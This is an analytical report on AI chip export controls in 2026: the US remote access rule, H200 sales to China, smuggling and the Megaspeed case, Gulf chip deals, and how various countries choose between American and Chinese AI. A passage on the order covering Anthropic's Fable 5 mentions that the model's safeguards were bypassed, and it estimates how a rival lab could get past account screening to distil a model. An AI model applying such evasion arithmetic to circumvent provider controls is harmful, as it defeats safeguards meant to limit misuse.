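The H200, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, is two generations behind the company's current Rubin chips and has the same TPP as the H100. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell it to approved Chinese customers, reversing a policy of near-total refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026, when officials began judging applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

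The conditions were strict. The text in the Federal Register limited shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped for use in the United States. Buyers had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. Independent testers in the United States had to check the chips before export, and Nvidia could not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. The US government charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips when they passed through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan.

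Washington eventually approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips arrived. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more companies had permission to buy. By August, China was issuing its own import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

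By November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Reuters reported both figures, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The chips in Hong Kong have about two thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

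On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. Even at $20,000 a chip, half the price Epoch AI assumes for a B300, that would pay for only 120,000 chips. Most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are therefore probably not included in that quarter's sales.

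In late November, US policy still allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, but Nvidia was not shipping them and China was not allowing bulk imports. The US government never approved sales of the more powerful Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### The remote access rule

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether this covered renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of US AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

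The Bureau of Industry and Security released the text of its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication three days later, even though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. On 1 December, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) still described the rule in its original form.

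The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A supplier also counts as knowing this if it is aware that it is highly probable. Officials will judge applications case by case.

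### How the threshold works

The rule applies above 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

or 95 servers with eight chips each. With newer hardware the number is smaller. National Law Review calculates that 223 B300 chips, or four of Nvidia's largest B300 racks, would exceed it.

The threshold is low, at less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single middle-tier customer import each year without a licence. Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule began to control closed models. The new rule will therefore cover many customers that could never train a frontier model on the chips they rent. But a few hundred chips are more than enough to run a finished model, and a low threshold makes it harder for a lab to split a large order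 into small ones.

The rule also counts data centres together if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital. A Chinese lab therefore cannot avoid the rule by spreading one training run over ten connected sites. But it might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and run a copy of a finished model at each, because the copies do not need to communicate. It would then have 7,000 chips without its rentals putting any operator over the threshold. The rule lets BIS respond by notifying particular companies that they need a licence.

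Lawyers read the threshold slightly differently. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 600 H100s to a Chinese carmaker and 200 to a Chinese games studio. As WilmerHale describes the rule, BIS adds up the access that all covered companies receive, so the total of 800 would require a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the computing power they allocate to each customer group. Under that approach, both rentals would fall below the threshold. BIS may settle the point in response to industry comments.

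The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company could in principle rent chips in Virginia that it could not rent in Malaysia, although American operators might refuse for other reasons.

### Customer checks, the transition and the exceptions

A chip seller must now know about a data centre's customers as well as the data centre itself. Before shipping, it should obtain evidence of the data centre's own checks on those customers, including whether companies or people in a restricted country directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume the seller knew about a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

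The checks also cover customers that train models for a restricted company or supply models to one. A Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese bank could trigger the licence requirement, even if the bank never logs in to the data centre.

The licensing obligation continues after the sale. If an operator in Germany buys chips for European customers and two years later starts renting 2,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that requires a licence. The operator must apply for the licence even if it bought the chips second-hand. Suppliers must tell buyers about this in writing. The obligation also applies if the chips are put into a foreign-made server.

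Data centres that already provided this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Operators that continue without one risk restrictions on their future chip purchases.

The rule exempts recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese-owned shopping or video app can keep using rented chips to choose what each user sees, as long as its supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption covers only systems used exclusively for that purpose and excludes any that generate text, images, video or software. The same chips can run both kinds of system, so compliance will depend on honest reports and on how much operators can see of what their customers do with the chips.

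Katten has found that the document is inconsistent about recommender systems. The binding text exempts them, but the introduction suggests that operators serving them may continue for only 90 days before needing a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than normal to be diverted to restricted users. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The commerce secretary can add other countries.

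The rule also restricts a third way to get computing power, in which a company designs its own chips and has a foreign factory make them. If the designer comes from a restricted country or one of the five new ones, the factory now has fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a controlled data-centre chip.

### Doubts about legal authority

BIS advised in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but it has not become law. WilmerHale points out that BIS seems to have believed it needed a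 new law and then acted without one.

The doubts are stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. BIS has long required licences for goods that an exporter knows will go to a prohibited use, so requiring one for new chips shipped to a data centre that serves Chinese labs is fairly conventional. It is much less clear that BIS can require a licence from a foreign company that bought its chips lawfully and is only selling computing time on them. BIS tries to solve this by classifying a change in how the chips are used as a transfer. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the new licences would lift for data centres that already serve restricted companies.

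BIS also says that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023. It reads the words "for an entity" in the older rule as covering a data centre where a Chinese company bought the capacity or uses more than half of it. BIS encourages operators that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments "contestable", and Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before reporting anything.

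An operator that went to court might win. But most operators need a steady supply of Nvidia chips, and BIS can restrict future shipments to them, so many will probably comply even if they doubt that the law requires it.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, after someone found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, the US government issued an order barring foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models. The order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 for everyone. The government lifted it on 30 June.

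It is reasonable to worry about a way to bypass a powerful model's safeguards, since a provider cannot take back help it has already given an attacker. But nationality is a poor guide to that danger, because an American criminal could use the same method despite a ban on foreigners. Shutting the model off for all users while engineers fix the flaw addresses the problem more directly, though it also cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong. A nationality ban makes more sense if the aim is to stop a rival state from using or distilling the model.

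Even for that purpose, a provider with millions of users has no quick way to apply such a ban. An internet address gives a user's rough location, which the user can disguise, and doesn't show their citizenship. Passport checks would work better for individuals, but they would take time to introduce and drive away many customers. Companies are even harder to check, because one corporate account may serve thousands of employees of many nationalities, and a firm that builds an app on the model has customers the provider never sees. Read literally, the order would also leave unclear what a lab should do about its own foreign researchers.

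A rival lab could distil a model with only a small amount of undetected access. Suppose one account can collect 10 million tokens a day without attracting attention. The lab would then need 40 accounts for ten days to gather 4 billion tokens, which is enough to distil R1. If the provider blocked 99 percent of the lab's attempts to open an account, the lab could still get 40 accounts by trying 4,000 times.

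The remote access rule also restricts customers by identity, but it is easier to apply than a similar rule for chatbots would be. It depends on where a company has its headquarters, which business records usually show, and it applies only to customers that rent hundreds of chips. A data-centre operator may have a few dozen such customers, while a chatbot provider would have to screen its whole user base.

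The legal position on hosted models is also unsettled. BIS has historically held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export if the user cannot download it. In November 2026 it removed the Diffusion Rule's control on closed model weights. The remote access rule now reaches some hosted models indirectly, because it covers foreign data centres that supply models to restricted companies. The rule could apply if a Chinese company used an American model heavily enough through a data centre in Ireland, but not if the same model ran in Ohio.

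A provider can reliably withdraw a hosted model from everyone or offer it only to a short list of vetted customers. Keeping the model open to the public while excluding people of particular nationalities is much harder, and Anthropic did not do it with Fable 5.

### China's controls on minerals

China's main restrictions cover materials from an earlier stage of the AI supply chain, where it is the dominant supplier. It restricted germanium exports in 2023, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Chinese officials can enforce these requirements fairly well because the goods leave through Chinese ports.

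The rule China announced in October 2025 went much further, because it would have covered magnets and related goods made abroad with traces of Chinese rare earths. The United States claims a similar power over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, but this is easier to enforce because only a few companies make advanced chips.

China postponed the October rule for one year as part of a trade truce with the United States, which suspended a rule that would have applied its export blacklist to affiliates of listed companies. That suspension was due to end in November 2026, but BIS has extended it to 10 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025), a page that also tracks later rules. The extension suggests that the truce held through the autumn, but it binds only the United States.

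China's own postponement of the October rule was also due to end in November, and it never covered the April 2025 licence requirement. After the United States issued the remote access rule, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not name any, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Stricter mineral controls would be an obvious choice, so manufacturers that use Chinese rare earths have good reason to keep preparing for the October rule.

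### Smuggling

Estimates of chip smuggling are imprecise. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a 2025 New York Times investigation, cites experts who thought smuggling networks had moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China. If they had moved 200,000 H100s, those chips would have nearly a quarter as much computing power as Huawei's expected output for 2026. That much computing power would matter a great deal to Chinese labs, but it would be less than 1 percent of what Nvidia makes in a year.

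The criminal cases are firmer evidence but involve far fewer chips. US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. In one recent case, they accuse a Californian man of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $40,000 each, that is about 7,500 chips, and it would take 27 such cases to reach the experts' estimate of 200,000. Either that estimate is too high or the authorities have caught only a small part of the trade. The charges alone are not enough to tell which, because their number depends on how hard investigators look.

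### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, began as the overseas arm of a Chinese games developer. It bought roughly $2 billion worth of Nvidia processors and supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. It is accused of making the chips available to Chinese companies or re-exporting them to China (Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*).

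The case became a political scandal in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed who is not related to him. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. The publicity has made it easy to confuse allegations with investigators' findings.

| Allegation | What the authorities have found | Response |
|---|---|---|
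| Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China | US inspectors suspected it in 2024 but lacked conclusive evidence; a US criminal investigation is open | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Alice Huang broke Singapore's laws | Singapore found insufficient evidence of a crime, though it suspected that she had played down her role | The Associated Press could not reach her |
| Alice Huang spied for China | The US Justice Department had reached no conclusion by mid-November | Beijing rejects the allegation |
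| A Megaspeed subsidiary received Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | No public finding | Nvidia argues that the Commerce Department had permitted shipments |

Singapore opened its investigation in February 2025, partly to examine possible false declarations about server purchases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). Megaspeed has since hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. American inspectors who visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes and worried that someone might ship it elsewhere after they left. Unopened boxes are a reasonable cause for suspicion, but an unfinished data centre could also contain them.

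Under official guidance at the time, Megaspeed could apparently rent computing power to Chinese companies from Malaysia without breaking US law, but sending them the chips would have been illegal. If BIS's new reading of its 2023 rule is right, renting was also illegal in any case where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre. Prosecutors might then have a case without proving that any chips entered China.

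On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive goods covered by US export rules. Officials will presume that licence applications should be denied. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. This is a judgement about risk, not a finding that diversion took place. Alibaba owns one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, which obtains computing capacity for it in Southeast Asia. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*.

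The listing's reach is also in dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, notes that it lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made products that contain US technology. That could matter because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS rejects this reading and says exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

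Enforcement was slow, whatever the investigators eventually find. The Commerce Department began its inquiry in 2024, Nvidia stopped approving direct sales in June 2025, and the blacklisting came 17 months later. Leading labs release several generations of models in that time. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a quarrel with China. BIS has also suspended its rule on affiliates, so it has to name each related company separately, and the owners of a blacklisted firm can set up a new one that is not on the list.

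## Supplying other countries on conditions, and how they respond

Export controls keep American chips from some buyers. For everyone else, the US government has to decide how much to sell and what to ask for in return. By late 2026 it had agreed to large chip exports to three Gulf states, with security requirements, and had picked 33 groups of companies to sell complete American AI systems abroad. China mostly offers open-weight models and cheap services, with fewer conditions, and many governments use technology from both countries.

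### Control, promotion and leverage

In *The AI Export Dilemma* (2024), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and analysts to describe three strategies in the American debate: control, diffusion and leverage. A later Carnegie article, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), replaces "diffusion" with the clearer word "promotion".

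Control means keeping the most advanced AI within a small club of close allies. Its supporters tend to expect dramatic breakthroughs within a few years, so they think even a short delay for everyone else justifies large sacrifices. They also worry that a government hosting a data centre could use its physical access to steal model weights or, if it thought a breakthrough was near, seize the building as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Each additional country at the frontier would also make the race harder to slow. But control works only while China cannot supply the buyers that Washington turns away.

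Promotion means selling widely before a rival does. Its supporters usually expect AI to spread through economies over decades, as electricity did, and Chinese substitutes to appear soon. Customers who have built their systems on one company's cloud find it expensive to leave, so the first seller has an advantage. Supporters point to US controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign competitors grow. Saudi Arabia, which had trouble buying American chips, increased its joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested in Zhipu.

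Leverage means selling in return for commitments. Some analysts would ask only for commitments about AI, such as reporting accidents, protecting model weights and checking who rents computing power. Others would also ask a buyer to drop Huawei, lower its trade barriers or let US forces use its bases. Either way, a buyer should concede no more than the difference in value between the American offer and its best alternative. If American chips are worth 100 to a country and Chinese ones 30, Washington can ask for concessions that reduce the country's benefit by up to 70. If Chinese chips improve to 80, the limit falls to 20.

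| Aim | Assumption about AI progress | Assumption about substitutes | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Fast, perhaps sudden | Rivals cannot supply them for years | A large jump in dangerous abilities, with few Chinese chips for export |
| Promotion | Gradual | Rivals will supply them soon | Buyers refused by the US quickly find good alternatives |
| Leverage | Fast enough that buyers want access now | Scarce today, but less so each year | Buyers accept costly conditions and keep to them |

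The evidence from 2026 supports different policies for chips and models. Huawei has few chips to export, so the United States can still refuse to sell its own or attach political conditions to their sale. A country that cannot get a closed American model can download an open Chinese one that is a few months behind, which favours promoting American models. Fast progress in cyber capabilities strengthens the case for controlling models, but they are also harder to control than chips. Winter-Levy points out that a person can consistently support controls on chips and oppose them on software.

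Pursuing any one aim too far creates problems. The Carnegie Endowment article warned that a strict American monopoly would anger the allies whose help Washington needs against China. Japan and the Netherlands could refuse further limits on chipmaking machines or relax the existing ones. Selling freely would make smuggling easier and give away bargaining power. Bargaining with every country separately would require dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than the State and Commerce Departments could handle. The article recommended keeping country groups like those in the AI Diffusion Rule, but with the whole EU, Israel and several other partners in the favoured group. It also proposed cutting the number of H100s a company in the middle group could buy each year without a licence from 1,700 to about 300.

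The Trump administration dropped the country caps and chose a mixture of promotion and individual deals.

### The American AI Exports Program

The United States promotes its AI abroad mainly through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in 2025. The US Commerce Department asked companies to form consortia and design complete packages of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to the title of a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher, *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

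Consortia submitted 78 applications between April and June 2026. On 16 November the department named 33 of them and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after the administration's term "super intelligence". The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 lead companies, since several lead more than one consortium. The software company Salesforce, for example, offers AI agents that run on its own cloud system and can use its own models or other companies'. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that US diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a "menu". Chosen packages get faster export licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

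A selected consortium gets government help finding customers, but it still has to win them. Many foreign buyers will already own part of a package. A ministry with its own data centre, for example, may want only a model and security software. The department seems to have recognised this, because on 30 November it opened a second route for consortia formed around a single deal, which need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. Buying layer by layer also makes it easier to replace one supplier later, which helps the buyer more than it advances an American aim of long-term dependence.

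The department named the consortia on the same day that its export control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, released the remote access rule. In the rule, the bureau warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules.

### The Gulf agreements

The Gulf states have money, land and energy, and the United States has the chips. The first big agreement was with the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a planned 5-gigawatt campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi. The first phase, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, is a project of the Emirati company G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

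In 2025 the United States also approved sales to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). If a GB300 counts as one B300, each company's limit is about 2.4 times the default cap the AI Diffusion Rule had set for a middle-tier country.

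The UAE has since gained better terms than Saudi Arabia. A US rule of July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the country into a group of close partners. Advanced chips still need a licence unless the buyer and every end user are on an approved list. The list includes Emirati government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies and their local subsidiaries. State-owned companies do not qualify automatically. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the November rule kept this arrangement.

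Under the rule, the two Emirati companies must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approved status. The rule does not specify what this involves. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that it could mean moving their headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing their shareholders, and that Abu Dhabi would probably rather keep its status than restructure the companies. Humain has only a licence, which the United States can revoke for a particular product or user.

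Qatar's agreement is the newest. It sets a limit of 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Two thirds are for data centres that American companies will run. The agreement also includes rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and the export control bureau will monitor compliance.

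| Country | Permission or plan | Main conditions | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in 2025; licence-free purchases for approved buyers since July 2026 | Approved end users; G42 and Core42 to become US companies or reapply | First 200 megawatts due in 2026, progress unclear |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain; deal with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips | Revocable licence | First 6,000 chips of the Nvidia deal due from the fourth quarter |
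| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Security, customer checks, US monitoring | Agreed on 23 November |

These figures are permissions and plans, and there is little public evidence of how many chips have arrived. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 21,000 of Humain's 27,000 chips would arrive from mid-2027, and only if the companies reach final agreements. An unnamed American customer would use 50 of the 84 megawatts, so Saudi Arabia would host the computing power without being its main user.

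War has also changed the Emirati plans. Iranian strikes damaged two of Amazon's Emirati data centres in March 2026, and a month later a video from Iran's military identified Stargate as a target, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). By September the UAE was revising its plan for the 5-gigawatt campus, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The National describes a network of smaller sites with underground facilities, air defences and duplicate power supplies. Splitting a cluster this way raises costs and can slow the training of large models, which works best when the chips are close together.

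The United States has received concessions and investment in return for its chips. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment, Emirati funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Core42 is building computing capacity in New York and Minneapolis. But Gulf states have not fully broken with China. The Emirati funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest there, and Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023. In 2024 Winter-Levy suspected that Trump might not bargain especially hard with Gulf leaders because of his personal ties to them. Democratic lawmakers have since asked whether an Abu Dhabi company's purchase of 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, influenced the chip approvals.

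The UAE deal also supports the warning about slow negotiations. Its terms took 14 months to go from the framework agreement to a published rule, even though the UAE is rich and Washington was keen to please it. A poorer government with less to offer could wait much longer. Pax Silica might eventually give such countries a common route to American investment, but its planned $250 million fund is tiny compared with the Gulf projects.

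### What China offers abroad

China's most successful AI model exports are open-weight models, which are free to download. A foreign company can use one from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu without an agreement between governments or approved status. Once the company has the file, neither Beijing nor the developer can attach new conditions. Open release wins users quickly but gives China little leverage over them, because they can switch to another model.

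Chinese companies also sell access to models, often at a fraction of American prices. Cloud services and data centres tend to keep customers longer, because customers store data there and train staff to use them. Alibaba and ByteDance are building capacity abroad, and Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies have expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America. The Chinese government also offers developing countries training places and a weather-warning system.

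Beijing's weak point is hardware. It has no offer to match the hundreds of thousands of chips in the Gulf agreements, but it may not need one to win customers who only want to run finished models. Winter-Levy noted in 2024 that running models does not always require the best chips, and that a government might prefer a Chinese data centre in its own country to a distant American cloud.

### A country choosing between the two

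A hypothetical country of 30 million people can buy Nvidia chips without a US licence. Its ministries and hospitals expect to use 5 trillion tokens a year. An American company offers to build a data centre there and sell the country's government a closed frontier model. Washington requires guards, controls on remote access and checks on every customer. The alternative is to run an open Chinese model on chips that the country's government owns.

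The American service would cost the government about $56 million a year at GPT-5.5's May 2026 price of $11.25 per million tokens, with no upfront payment.

For the local system, suppose 500 B300 chips are enough. At $40,000 each they cost $20 million, and servers, networking and a building might double that to $40 million, or $10 million a year over four years. Humain's plans imply that each chip needs about 2.3 kilowatts, so electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour adds $1 million a year. Thirty engineers at $100,000 each add $3 million, for a total of about $14 million a year.

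| | American data centre, closed model | Government's own chips, open Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | About $56 million | About $14 million |
| Quality | The best on general sale | Roughly three to eight months behind |
| Who can see the data | The American operator, to some extent | Nobody outside the government, if it secures the system |
| If Washington withdraws approval | The service could stop at once | The system keeps running, but new chips may not arrive |
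| If Chinese developers stop publishing | No effect | The model keeps working, but has no successor |

The comparison depends on how much the country uses. With a tenth of the tokens, the American bill would fall to $5.6 million, while a government that had already bought 500 chips would still pay most of the $14 million. It could also buy the full 5 trillion tokens of Kimi K2.6 from a commercial provider for less than $9 million. Running the model on its own chips therefore costs about $5 million a year more, but it lets the government keep control of its data and of whether the service is shut off.

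In theory, buying Huawei's chips would end the country's dependence on Nvidia, and the hardware for running a trained model could cost about the same. But Huawei might not deliver, and using its chips could cause problems with the US government. So the realistic option for a local system is a Chinese model running on American chips.

It could also use both offers, sending the hardest 10 percent of its work to the American model and doing the rest locally. It would then pay about $20 million a year, and its engineers would know how to move work between the two. This choice would be harder in Brazil, Indonesia or Malaysia, because a government there needs a US licence to buy the 500 chips, while an American company can bring in its own without one.

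### What sovereign AI means

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control the AI systems and infrastructure it depends on. Governments use the phrase for very different projects, so it helps to distinguish between owning a system, hosting it and being able to switch away from it.

A state that hosts a system has it on its territory, under its police and courts, but may own none of it. Qatar will host 300,000 chips, most of which it will not own. Hosting can also concentrate risk. In September 2026 Amazon said that it could not restore data held only in one of its damaged Emirati zones, so customers who had kept all their data there lost access to it.

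A country can also own data that is hosted abroad. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. EnterpriseAM reports that the UAE is interested in such "digital embassies", though no Gulf state has one. The difficulty is finding a host that will accept sensitive foreign data it cannot inspect.

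A state that can switch suppliers is protected from the loss of one, even if it owns and hosts very little. Suppose a government puts the chance of a cut-off at 5 percent a year, and a year without the service would cost it $200 million. Its expected loss is $10 million a year. If it can move to another supplier within a month, the expected loss falls to less than $1 million, so it should be willing to pay up to about $9 million a year to be able to switch. To do so, it would need to keep its data in common formats, test a second model regularly and avoid features that only one cloud has. Training its own frontier model would cost far more and might still leave it dependent on foreign chips.

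Switching to another model or cloud company does not reduce a country's dependence on Nvidia if every alternative also runs on Nvidia chips.

### Singapore

Singapore takes part in American alliances and also uses Chinese models. It helped found Pax Silica and has been considering an invitation to join WAICO. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. It built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Starting from open models saves the programme most of the cost of training and lets it switch base models when a better one appears.

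Singapore's position in Pax Silica has not brought it easier access to chips. It signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, and the next day Washington announced that advanced chips for Singapore would need a licence. Israel, another founder, is also at a disadvantage. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot become "authorized" under the new rule, so those without existing approval face immediate disruption. Governments that joined hoping for preferential treatment may reasonably ask Washington what it is offering.

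### Malaysia and Indonesia

Malaysia has tried to host data centres for both sides, but US pressure has made this harder. In May 2025, days after the United States issued its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on them. The minister's office quickly withdrew the remarks. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transshipment of American AI chips. This did not satisfy the United States, which included Malaysia in the licence requirement of November 2026.

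Because American companies are exempt, that requirement could leave Malaysia with as many data centres but less control over them. This may be acceptable to a government that mainly wants jobs and investment, but it is a serious obstacle for one that wants its own companies to run national systems.

Indonesia faces the same licence requirement and signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026. Signing gives it a vote on the organisation's council and perhaps some training, but no chips, so it still needs American approval for a large data centre. Chinese open models are the easiest part of either stack for it to obtain.

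### India

India has joined the American side more firmly, signing the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations and staying out of WAICO. It still wants its own models and computing capacity. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, rents out computing power at subsidised prices and supports Indian developers. Much of that computing power comes from American chips, so the programme mainly widens access and builds skills.

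India's size gives it more bargaining power than most buyers have. The Carnegie Endowment article predicted that India would quickly reach the AI Diffusion Rule's cap of 50,000 H100s and recommended raising the cap. It also suggested that the United States use chips to seek lower trade barriers, reduced Indian purchases of Russian oil and a crackdown on smuggling. India never had to make these concessions for a higher cap, because the United States abandoned the rule. India does not face the licence requirement that applies to Singapore under the November 2026 rule, which suggests that Washington's view of smuggling risk matters more than the date a country joined Pax Silica.

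### The European Union

The EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026, the same month that the European Commission proposed a technology package to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The package's main proposals are a Cloud and AI Development Act, to expand computing capacity in Europe, and a second Chips Act, to strengthen its semiconductor industry. Both need approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

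Doing both is consistent, because Europe will need American chips for years whatever it builds, and Pax Silica's declaration does not oblige it to buy anything. But the EU did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, so its support for joint controls is less certain.

The Commission had already planned up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. All five would have 500,000 chips, about 8 percent of the number that Nvidia should produce in 2026. Europe would own and host the data centres, but if the chips come from Nvidia, it would still depend on an American company for replacements. European developers such as Mistral would have more computing power, and European governments would find it easier to leave American cloud providers.

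### The case for a third stack

Some Europeans want to go further and build a third AI stack with other middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea and Canada. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models strengthened their argument, because it barred all foreigners from using them, including citizens of allied countries. A government whose hospitals used Fable 5 would have lost access with almost no warning.

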